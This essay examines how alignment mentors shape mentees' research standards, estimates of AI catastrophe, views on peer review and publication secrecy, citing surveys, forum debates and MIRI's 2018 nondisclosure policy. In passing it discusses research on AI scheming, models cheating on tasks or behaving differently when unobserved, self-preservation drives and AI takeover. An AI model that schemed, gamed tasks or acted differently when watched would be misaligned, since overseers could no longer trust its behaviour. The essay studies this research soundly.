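*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that alignment needs different standards from the rest of AI research for two reasons. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, but alignment researchers have to show that nobody can make it do certain things. They also care more about the worst case than the average one.

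Testing alone can't get very far towards such a standard. If the mentee had found no cheating in 300 tasks, she could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 1 per cent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To show with the same confidence that it was below one in a million, she would need about three million tasks without a failure. Even then, she would have to assume that real tasks resemble her test tasks, and that the model behaves the same way when there is no sign that anyone is checking. Someone has to argue for those assumptions, so a mentee who wants to make claims about safety needs some of Victor's training as well as Daniel's.

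Navaie also checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine had a substantive discussion of their limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28 per cent.

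The four papers with worst-case results were all on robustness or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failures). None of the six papers on interpretability or training from human feedback had any. This is partly because red-teamers study worst cases. Still, someone who trains in interpretability may read many papers before finding one that reports a worst case, and may not think to report one herself.

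Alignment researchers sometimes accept a single case as evidence. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, lists "existence proofs" among the ways safety experiments make speculative risks tangible. One clear case is enough to show that something can happen, but not how often it happens or why.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. It compares this work to earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language, and asks researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper controls, state their theories more clearly and take more care when describing models as if they had minds. Daniel would ask for most of this anyway. A mentee whose mentor became known for a striking transcript might instead learn that the work is finished once they have found one.

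### Mentors who rule out a method

Some mentors discourage research with human subjects, such as testing a safeguard on real users. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about this kind of research and interviewed 17 of them.

Survey participants rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, ranging from people losing skills to human extinction. For serious risks that already exist, researchers who study AI's social effects rated methods with human subjects 0.74 points higher than methods without them. Technical researchers also preferred methods with human subjects, but by about 0.32 points less. They were also more likely to say that uncertainty about the methods had held them back. Mentors who have never run a study with human subjects can't easily teach others to run one.

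In the interviews, several researchers said that mentors or institutions had discouraged or undervalued such work. One doctoral student described an adviser who only wanted to improve benchmark scores. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. The student had learned the adviser's standards without adopting them, so the thesis alone might make the adviser seem more persuasive than he was.

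Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who agreed to interviews were probably already interested in research with human subjects. A student who had adopted a mentor's dislike of such research would have had less reason to volunteer, so the interviews are better for detecting resistance to mentors than agreement with them.

### What newcomers learn in public

Mentees also pick up standards from the wider community. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies how people concerned with catastrophic risk from AI form a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. It analyses the community's social, intellectual and organisational practices, and mostly leaves aside neighbouring groups, such as AI ethics researchers. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work, the study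 examined four sites: forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice.

A newcomer could learn something about evidence from forums, forecasting, papers and prize competitions. On a forum, she sees which arguments people take seriously. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, LessWrong moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and readers vote posts up or down. Forecasting gets her used to putting a number on a belief. Papers show her what a finished result looks like, and prize competitions show her what judges will pay for. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works as a whole, so their study can't show how much any one newcomer learns from each source.

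These sources mostly deal with finished work. Forum readers can tell the mentee that her post is unconvincing, but they never see the plots she threw away, and they can't ask for a control before she has spent a month without one. They also wouldn't know that she had measured cheating with the same detector she trained against, unless she mentioned it. Daniel noticed because he had the details in front of him and knew what to ask. A mentor probably contributes most to a mentee's standards through this early criticism, which nobody else can give.

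If strangers on the forums keep objecting to something a mentor has always accepted, the mentee has a reason to ask him about it.

### The dispute over peer review

Academic peer review is supposed to provide criticism from outside a researcher's immediate circle, and alignment researchers disagree about how much they lose by skipping it. Many of the newcomers L Rudolf L asked about seemed to become more suspicious of their own results after one round of peer review. Someone who never submits a paper has to learn that suspicion from a mentor or colleagues.

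An article in Transformer sets out the critics' case that safety researchers may mistake agreement within the group for truth, because they are concentrated in a few cities, where they often share funders, offices and friends. It quotes *Lessons from a Chimp*, which says that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and warns of groupthink. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

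David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia tend to give three reasons for not publishing in the usual places: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are busy and nobody wants to do it. A mentor who never learned to write such papers can't teach mentees how, so the inability can pass from one generation to the next.

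People who defend working outside peer review say the review process is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time when new models appear so often. Reviews can also be poor. Overworked reviewers have handed papers to ChatGPT often enough that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, condemned the practice.

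In *Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2024) objects that academics' intuitive sense of what a good paper looks like favours novel, fashionable and visibly laborious work over useful work. He recalls a simple idea about alignment that Abram Demski explained in a couple of sentences of a blog post in 2018. A few months later, a DeepMind group published a 36-page paper with much the same conclusion. Byrnes accepts that the extra pages added something, but thinks Demski's sentences would have been at least as helpful to most readers, and that no journal would have printed them.

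Byrnes points out that a bad idea of success also corrupts research taste, because a mentee who learns it becomes skilled at finding the wrong projects. She may not notice, since people seldom see that they have such a taste until they rebel against it. An adviser who needs surprising results for conferences might teach her to skip a dull but worthwhile check.

In one of Byrnes's own examples, some of what looked like a display of effort was evidence that readers needed. Byrnes thought a 22-page paper by Rohin Shah, Stuart Russell and others would have made a nice little blog post. Shah replied that the main argument needed roughly 22 pages for its intended audience. He and his coauthors had also written working code, because people wouldn't otherwise have believed that existing methods could solve the problem, and some didn't believe it even then. Byrnes corrected the essay.

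But Shah was annoyed by the reviews too. One reviewer had complained that the main paper contained no computational results but, according to Byrnes, didn't explain how such results would have improved it. Daniel also asked for more results, but he could say which mistake each one would detect. A mentee needs to learn the difference between these two requests, and could learn it from a good reviewer or a good mentor.

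Researchers who leave academia can still pick up bad taste. In the comments, Byrnes compared the votes for several recent LessWrong posts. Two that together took about a month of full-time work scored 71 and 36, while three that took a few hours each scored 57, 60 and 121. Byrnes thinks that catchy titles and popular controversies win votes, and that the thoroughness reviewers like, such as a full survey of earlier work, loses them. Someone who learned her standards from those votes would have little reason to look up earlier work.

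The choice between the two systems is also less stark than when Krueger wrote. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, from its title and abstract. It counted 9 safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count was already 999, or 8.3 per cent of accepted papers, before NeurIPS had taken place. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers more conferences and found a similar rise, from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Both counts cover AI safety as a whole, not only alignment.

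These figures show how much peer-reviewed research is about safety, not what share of alignment research is peer-reviewed. Calculating that share would require a count of all the forum posts, preprints and company reports that never go through peer review. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey of peer-reviewed work, acknowledges that it leaves out a significant part of the field, including the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

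The nearest available figure is for AI research as a whole. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that 43.5 per cent of 921 preprints cited in public comments on AI regulation had later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The share for computer science preprints can be as high as 66 per cent, though some of the cited preprints were recent and may still be published in such a venue. If alignment is similar, a mentee will read a lot of influential work that no outside reviewer has checked, and will depend on her mentor to tell her what to believe.

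*An alignment journal* proposes to make peer review more useful to the field by reviewing foundational alignment research quickly, paying reviewers, attributing their reviews and having them write a summary of each paper. This would answer the complaint about speed and some of the complaints about quality. It might also help with arguments like Victor's, which an ordinary conference reviewer may reject for having no experiment. Whether it would make the field less insular depends on who the reviewers are. The people best able to judge such an argument may have learned how from the author's own mentor, and so could easily miss the same mistakes as the author.

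## Levels of pessimism about AI catastrophe

A mentee who doubts her mentor's p(doom) can't test it with an experiment, and asking other experts won't help much because their estimates vary so widely. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks it is effectively zero.

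### How widely researchers differ

AI researchers in general tend to give catastrophe a low probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. One version of its question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

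Answers to such questions are not very precise. In the previous year's survey, the median was 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, and 10 per cent for the same outcome caused by humans failing to control AI. The second outcome is a case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and many of them may have been unsure whether to answer 5 or 10.

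People who work on catastrophic risk give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in that field asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The question didn't mention AI, so the figures include other causes, such as nuclear war. The organisers had also invited people who already thought these risks were worth devoting their careers to.

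Even one person's figure depends on what counts as doom. In the discussion of the summit results, a researcher gave a 35 per cent chance of AI taking over within ten years, and mostly agreed with a colleague who thinks a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. This researcher's p(doom) could be 35 per cent if doom means takeover, or about 9 per cent if it means extinction. Figures above 10 per cent are common when less severe outcomes count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For 18 of 24 risks, the experts put the chance of an outcome that severe within five years above 10 per cent, if the world carries on as usual.

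*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to work out a p(doom), since nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. Some surveys don't ask for a p(doom). Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone with a p(doom) of 2 per cent could also favour slowing or stopping.

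Field didn't ask for a p(doom) either, but asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average answers to four of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
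| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field describes two clusters of belief about AI, one that it is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. The safety researchers were much closer to the second, but apparently only seven of them answered, since all nine of their averages are exact multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also based. Their averages may therefore reflect what one group of junior researchers had come to think, or had already thought when they applied.

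Safety researchers also disagree with each other. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them to give their own views instead of deferring to others. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes power, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, or about people gradually losing influence as institutions collapse. McLean had expected less opposition to the standard views. The full range of opinion was probably wider, because nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older and notably pessimistic organisation that many interviewees criticised.

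### A number, the reasons for it and a mood

A mentee who becomes more pessimistic under a pessimistic mentor may have adopted the mentor's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, his reasons for it, or his mood. She can adopt any one of these without the others.

Suppose a mentor with three mentees puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2050 at 30 per cent. Priya gives the same figure, but can't say what would raise or lower it. Tom can explain the mentor's argument better than the mentor can, and thinks it supports about 8 per cent. Lena has never given a figure, but she has stopped paying into her pension and goes quiet when friends talk about having children. A survey of p(doom) estimates alone would detect the mentor's influence on Priya but not on Tom or Lena.

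The mood is the hardest of the three to study. Some of the few descriptions of it come from a visitor to Berkeley who, in February 2023, asked people mostly involved in alignment which subjects social pressure made it hard to think about. The visitor held fewer than ten formal interviews and about 30 informal conversations, which led to a set of short anonymous vignettes based on around ten people. The visitor chose some vignettes because they might be typical and others because they were surprising, so they can't show how common any experience was.

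Three of the vignettes describe very different responses to the idea of AI catastrophe. "Ajax" tried to feel what it would be like if everyone he loved were killed, because he believed that wishful thinking would stop him from working hard. "Antony" kept returning to scenarios with a very high p(doom) and flinching away, partly because he feared the state of mind he would be in if he thought them through. "Romeo", who had just arrived for an AI safety programme, was relieved to be among people who took the end of the world seriously, and felt that he had come home. A mentee who joined a group of people like Ajax might come to think that serious researchers despair, even if nobody there gave her a probability.

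### Arguments and deference

Argument is the most respectable way for a mentor to pass on an outlook, but it is hard for a mentee to adopt an argument without taking some of it on trust. Nanda's 2022 essay *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* describes how he was told as a newcomer to form an "inside view", an argument of his own that leads from reasonable starting beliefs to a conclusion without relying on anyone's authority. He thought this meant he had to work out alone, before he graduated, whether AI was dangerous and which research would help, and the stress almost made him give up on the field.

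A slower, more sociable approach worked for Nanda. He did three internships in a year, asked the researchers he met how their work would reduce the risk, and paraphrased their answers back to them. At first he thought, roughly, that intelligence is powerful and that clever people were worried. Later he could explain how training might leave a neural network with goals of its own, which it would pursue by seeking power. He noticed that he was still deferring to others a lot, for example on whether human-level AI would come at all and whether it would come from deep learning.

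A mentee can recite a long argument while still trusting her mentor that each step follows from the last. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, argues more harshly that when someone we trust gives a date for advanced AI along with technical reasons, we may think the reasons persuaded us when they only gave us an excuse to defer. One way for a mentee to check is to ask whether the same reasons would persuade her if they came from a stranger.

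Nanda doesn't think deference is shameful, and he happily defers on biological risks to people who have thought about them for longer. But he advises asking whether an expert who was wrong would find out, as mathematicians do when a proof fails and moral philosophers do not. By this standard, a mentor deserves more deference about how to train a model than about whether models will kill everyone.

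Nanda also gives a reason to adopt a view without fully believing it. If ten good researchers all believe different things, someone with no way to choose between them should give each a 10 per cent chance of being right. But she will get more done by fully adopting one researcher's views and working on that research agenda than by acting on a blend of all ten. This is sensible advice for getting research done, but it also suggests how a mentee could take on a mentor's pessimism by accident. A mentee who plans her work for a year as though AI will be dangerous by 2030, because her mentor does, may forget that the date was a working assumption.

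People who follow the subject do say they defer to others, though often not to a mentor. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, another site where people discuss AI risk, answered a survey about whom they deferred to on when advanced AI would arrive. They named themselves and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else, followed by Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. These are all well-known writers on the subject, so a respondent could follow them without meeting them. A mentee and her mentor may therefore expect advanced AI at the same time because both read Cotra.

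The survey asked about dates, not catastrophe, and anyone could take part. One reader pointed out that respondents may also have overstated how much they thought for themselves, because the community admires independent thinking. Another reader's view was still heavily influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates, although this reader would have given those dates less weight if seeing them for the first time now. If the first figures people hear influence them this much, a mentor can more easily shape the views of mentees who arrive knowing little.

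### What people can say without losing standing

Mentees can also learn an outlook from what people around them avoid saying. "Hamlet", a young safety researcher in the Berkeley vignettes, had come to find mentors and collaborators, and he avoided any question that might sound stupid in case they dismissed him. By the time the vignettes appeared, he agreed with this account less strongly. But a newcomer in his position can't easily ask why a very capable AI would want to harm anyone, since everyone else seems to know. He can pick up the group's mood and its estimate of the risk without asking, but he is likely to miss the reasons behind them.

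"Fang" had most of his friends and colleagues in effective altruism, the movement that much of AI safety grew out of, and he feared that they would drift away if he left. This made it hard for him to ask whether the movement, including its work on alignment, was doing any good. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, has described social pressure over timelines.

The pressure can also silence pessimists. "Othello" suspected that a friend's work at an AI company might turn out to be anything from insignificant to the end of civilisation, but he didn't say so because he wasn't certain and it would have been unbearably awkward. A mentee at such a company may hear her colleagues talk about catastrophe less than they think about it.

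### Counting one opinion five times

When people don't say where their views come from, others can't tell how much evidence those views provide. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggests that people may be treating one another's timelines as independent when they all come from perhaps ten people. It suggests the same happens with p(doom).

In an invented example, a mentee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent joins a group of five colleagues, and finds that every one of them is deeply worried. She reasons that a thoughtful person would be twice as likely to be this worried if a catastrophe really were coming. Each colleague's worry therefore doubles her odds. If k people provide independent evidence of this strength,

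odds after = odds before × 2ᵏ

A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the odds five times gives 32 to 9, a probability of 32/41, or 78 per cent.

She then learns that all five colleagues took their view from the mentor who runs the group. They are passing on one person's judgment, so she should double her odds only once, which gives 2 to 9, or 18 per cent.

| Independent sources of worry | Her probability of catastrophe |
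|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |

If two of the five had formed their views independently and the other three had followed the mentor, she would have three sources and should end up at 47 per cent. So she needs to know both what her colleagues believe and how they came to believe it. The same mistake can make people complacent. Five optimistic colleagues who each halved her odds would bring her down to about 0.3 per cent, but if they were all repeating one optimistic mentor, her estimate should fall only to about 5 per cent.

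The factor of two is only a guess. If the colleagues are worried mainly because worried people applied to the group, their worry is weak evidence about the risk, and she should hardly change her figure.

A group can also talk itself into more certainty over time. Nanda imagines working on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is a little sceptical of Alice, but he sees that two people now believe in the problem, so he works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three believers. To avoid this, Nanda tries to separate his own view from what he believes after considering other people's views. If the mentee's five colleagues did the same, each could tell her that they would have said 10 per cent themselves, but say 25 because the mentor says 40. She would then know to count the mentor's estimate only once. Over time, though, people tend to lose track of the difference between the two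 figures.

### How far people's views move

Two studies measured changes in views about AI catastrophe, though neither studied mentoring.

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

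Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. This sounds like a large change, but the mean rose by only six points, to 57 per cent, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 went up and six went down. Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
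|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event showed that an hour's contact, about the length of a MATS fellow's weekly meeting with a mentor, can change what a newcomer says. The students who were new to entrepreneurship also seemed to respond most to their mentors. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction and answered the second survey right after hearing a persuasive speaker, and no one surveyed them again a month later. Among the experts, only two people account for the fall.

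The other study brought together people whose views were already settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of debate in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

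The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate may not have caused that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to the risk since the release of GPT-4.

Each side understood the other's arguments well enough to summarise them, and the disagreement seemed to go deeper than misunderstanding. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things.

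This is close to the disagreement between Daniel and Victor about whether an argument can replace an experiment. It suggests that a mentor could make a mentee more pessimistic without discussing catastrophe. If Victor teaches his mentee to trust long arguments about systems that don't exist yet, she may find the case for doom more convincing when she comes across it a year later. Comparing their p(doom)s at the end of the fellowship would not reveal this effect.

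The two groups' levels of concern also differed less than these figures suggest. When the question covered a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. Both groups expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics by around 2450 and the worried group by around 2045. One sceptic wrote that even a 1 per cent risk was high, so someone they mentored might learn to give a very low p(doom) and still worry a good deal.

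Participants on both sides expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because a trusted person's change of mind would suggest new information, though it may also reflect a wish to agree with friends. A mentee who became more worried when her mentor did could have done so for either reason.

### Fellows who could not explain the risk

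Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that at the end of a MATS programme half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. If he is right, mentors probably don't reliably pass on their outlook.

A former fellow from the fourth and eighth cohorts thought this was, sadly, somewhat true. Some people in the eighth cohort had no particular concern about existential risk, or seemed never to have thought about it. But the fellow believed most were very concerned, and a poll the fellow ran during the programme suggested that a significant minority had pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Both can be true, because people can be very concerned about a risk they can't explain. They might have picked up the group's mood, and perhaps a probability of catastrophe, without learning the reasons behind it.

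The former fellow proposed testing applicants, without internet access or a chatbot, on questions such as why something smarter than us would be dangerous. A critic of the proposal replied that people would learn to game the test, and that someone can do excellent work for alignment, such as building software tools for researchers, without believing in the risk. Another participant answered that anyone who doesn't care about the risk will take a better-paid job. The critic pointed out that people also work out of curiosity or pride in doing something well, but the other participant thought building more powerful AI would satisfy both more easily. Someone else worried about fellows who do good research at MATS and then join a company to make its models more capable, and thought those who really understood the arguments would be less likely to do so.

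Both sides of this argument assume that a mentor won't supply the missing outlook. This may be because the mentor doesn't have it. Some participants suspected that MATS's newer mentors care more about coding and running experiments than about the case for existential risk. A mentor who does have it may spend the weekly hour on the fellow's code instead, or may think she already knows it.

One participant suggested that MATS selected its early fellows more for their interest in what was then a niche subject, and selects recent ones more for coding. If having a worried mentor were enough to make a fellow worried, this change wouldn't matter much. So if concern has declined, much of the earlier concern that people might credit to mentors probably came from selection. But this rests on the impressions of a few people, some of whom wanted MATS to recruit differently. Nobody has tested what fellows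 can explain at the beginning and end of the programme.

### Social pressure or good arguments

In a forum debate in early 2023, a sceptic observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to think AI is more dangerous, and took this as a sign of social pressure. The sceptic also argued that no community had worked as hard to find reasons to relax about AI as this one had to find reasons to worry.

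A defender of the pessimists accepted that there was some social pressure toward pessimism, but thought there was more pressure against it everywhere else. The idea that AI will kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and most people dismiss it before looking at the arguments. On this view, a newcomer in Berkeley becomes more worried because she can finally discuss the idea with people who don't laugh. The defender also thought that after so many years of argument on both sides, people were unlikely to have missed a decisive reason to relax.

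Both explanations predict that people will become more worried after they arrive, so we can't use the observed increase to choose between them. Selection could also account for some of the increase, because people who are already becoming more worried have more reason to move. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 mentees agreed with their mentors before the mentoring began.

Surveys don't settle the question either. Field found that the experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all the experts, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. Perhaps people become worried when they learn the arguments, or perhaps only people who are already worried bother to learn them. In the Harvard audience, people who had read a lot about the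 subject gave no higher estimates before the talk than people who had read little. This is some evidence against the first explanation, though everyone there had been interested enough to come.

The sceptic gave an example of pressure over a particular argument. One way to estimate the risk of catastrophe is to list the steps it would require and multiply their probabilities. Six steps at 80 per cent each give 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. Soares has argued that this method is biased, because a catastrophe might come about in many ways and avoiding one might require many things to go right. If survival requires six things, each with an 80 per cent chance, the probability of survival is 26 per cent and that of catastrophe is 74 per cent.

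The sceptic felt expected to treat Soares's argument as conclusive rather than give it some weight. The defender found the argument convincing but agreed that it was wrong to say no reasonable person could reject it. A mentee who learns only one of these two ways of framing the problem will also absorb much of her answer from it.

Some people try to correct for social pressure by discounting what pessimists tell them. One commenter found the arguments for high risk persuasive, but ended up near 5 per cent after discounting, and saw that this practice could encourage pessimists to exaggerate. If a mentor believes the risk is 20 per cent and everyone halves his figure, he has to say 40 to convey his view. His mentees might then adopt the 40, unaware that he had inflated it for outsiders. Another person suspected that 5 per cent had become a polite way to say "I can't rule it out", and asked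 why so few people said one in a thousand.

The sceptic's evidence shows that a newcomer's growing worry is weak evidence of danger, but not that the worry is mistaken. A mentee who wants to know what her own estimate of the risk is based on can ask what would change it. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute study, a worried person whose estimate is 25 per cent thinks that some event has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7 per cent. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If the mentee can't think of any event that would change her estimate this much, except her mentor changing his mind, she is probably deferring to him.

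### Anthropic researchers state their estimates in public

Mentees have often had to guess their mentors' outlook, but in September 2026 several senior researchers stated theirs publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If Coxon is right, the people who worked with them had been learning an outlook hidden from the public.

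Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has mentored MATS fellows, publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote in a post, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

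Hubinger's figure is unusually clear because it comes with an outcome and a deadline. Yet Shendruk, who argues that no data support such figures, quoted Hubinger's words correctly and then described them as a forecast for 2030, about six years too early. If a journalist can misstate the deadline with the quotation on the same page, a mentee who hears the figure over lunch may easily do the same. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, spoke out in the same week without giving a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which is a different and sooner outcome than everyone dying.

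Coxon's thread reached more than 100 million views within days, while a similar warning from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had reached about one million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg points out that a larger audience doesn't make Coxon more credible than Sharma, because a belief can spread just by becoming more visible. The mentee with five worried colleagues should be careful too. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work on safety at the same company and presumably talk to one another, so they count as more than one source only if they reached their views independently.

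Hubinger's mentees no longer have to infer the number from how hurried their mentor seems, and they can ask for the reasons behind it. But future applicants can also read it before deciding whether to apply. If Hubinger's next fellows turn out to be pessimists, it will therefore be harder to tell whether they became pessimists under Hubinger or already were.

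## Attitudes to publication and secrecy

Publishing a research result, unlike stating a p(doom) in public, might help someone build a dangerous system. Alignment researchers often learn something new about how AI systems work, and companies can use it to make their systems more powerful. So a mentee has to learn when to publish, who should see a draft first, and what she may tell a friend at another organisation.

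Suppose she finds out why a language model forgets instructions it received early in a long conversation. Her fix keeps the model obeying its safety rules, but also makes it better at long tasks of every kind. She guesses that the finding has a 60 per cent chance of saving safety researchers four weeks of work, and a 10 per cent chance of saving four weeks for people building more powerful systems. On average, publishing would bring safety research forward by 2.4 weeks and more powerful systems by 0.4 weeks.

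To decide, she also needs to know how many weeks of safety research would make up for dangerous systems arriving one week sooner. She should publish if the answer is less than 2.4/0.4, or six. A mentor whose answer is three would publish, and one whose answer is ten would not, even if both accepted her estimates. If her mentor only tells her to keep the result private, she may think he considers it unusually dangerous, when he is just more pessimistic than she is.

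She could show the draft to a few people instead. If each reader independently has a 2 per cent chance of passing the idea on, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with five readers and 45 per cent with 30. The readers most likely to spot a mistake may work for a company that could use the idea.

A research group can write a rule about publication, such as "show the team lead anything open to misuse before you post it". The rule doesn't specify which misuses count, whether giving a talk counts as posting, or how long to wait if the lead is away. A new researcher learns these details by watching people apply the rule. If her mentor sends the lead one draft in ten, she will probably send about the same share, though not necessarily the drafts he would have chosen.

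### MIRI's 2018 policy

MIRI has the best-known written policy on secrecy in alignment research. In 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran the organisation, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside MIRI unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about ideas such as optimisation, and Soares thought it was very hard to predict where that would lead. He thought MIRI should share its discoveries as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds for a result. This keeps errors under control but doesn't make computers any faster. But the discoveries might be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the invention of machine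 learning. In that case, publishing them could speed up dangerous AI, perhaps five or ten years later.

The policy was also meant to help people think. Researchers had tended to avoid ideas that they worried might lead somewhere dangerous. They reported thinking more freely after MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process. Under the policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers before releasing it more widely.

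Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines. Soares thought most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and that MIRI's researchers could make faster progress if they didn't stop to explain themselves.

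The evidence that working in private helped came from the researchers' own impressions. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from outside. *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader's response, called the policy sensible for an organisation wholly focused on research, but a very bad strategy for building a field.

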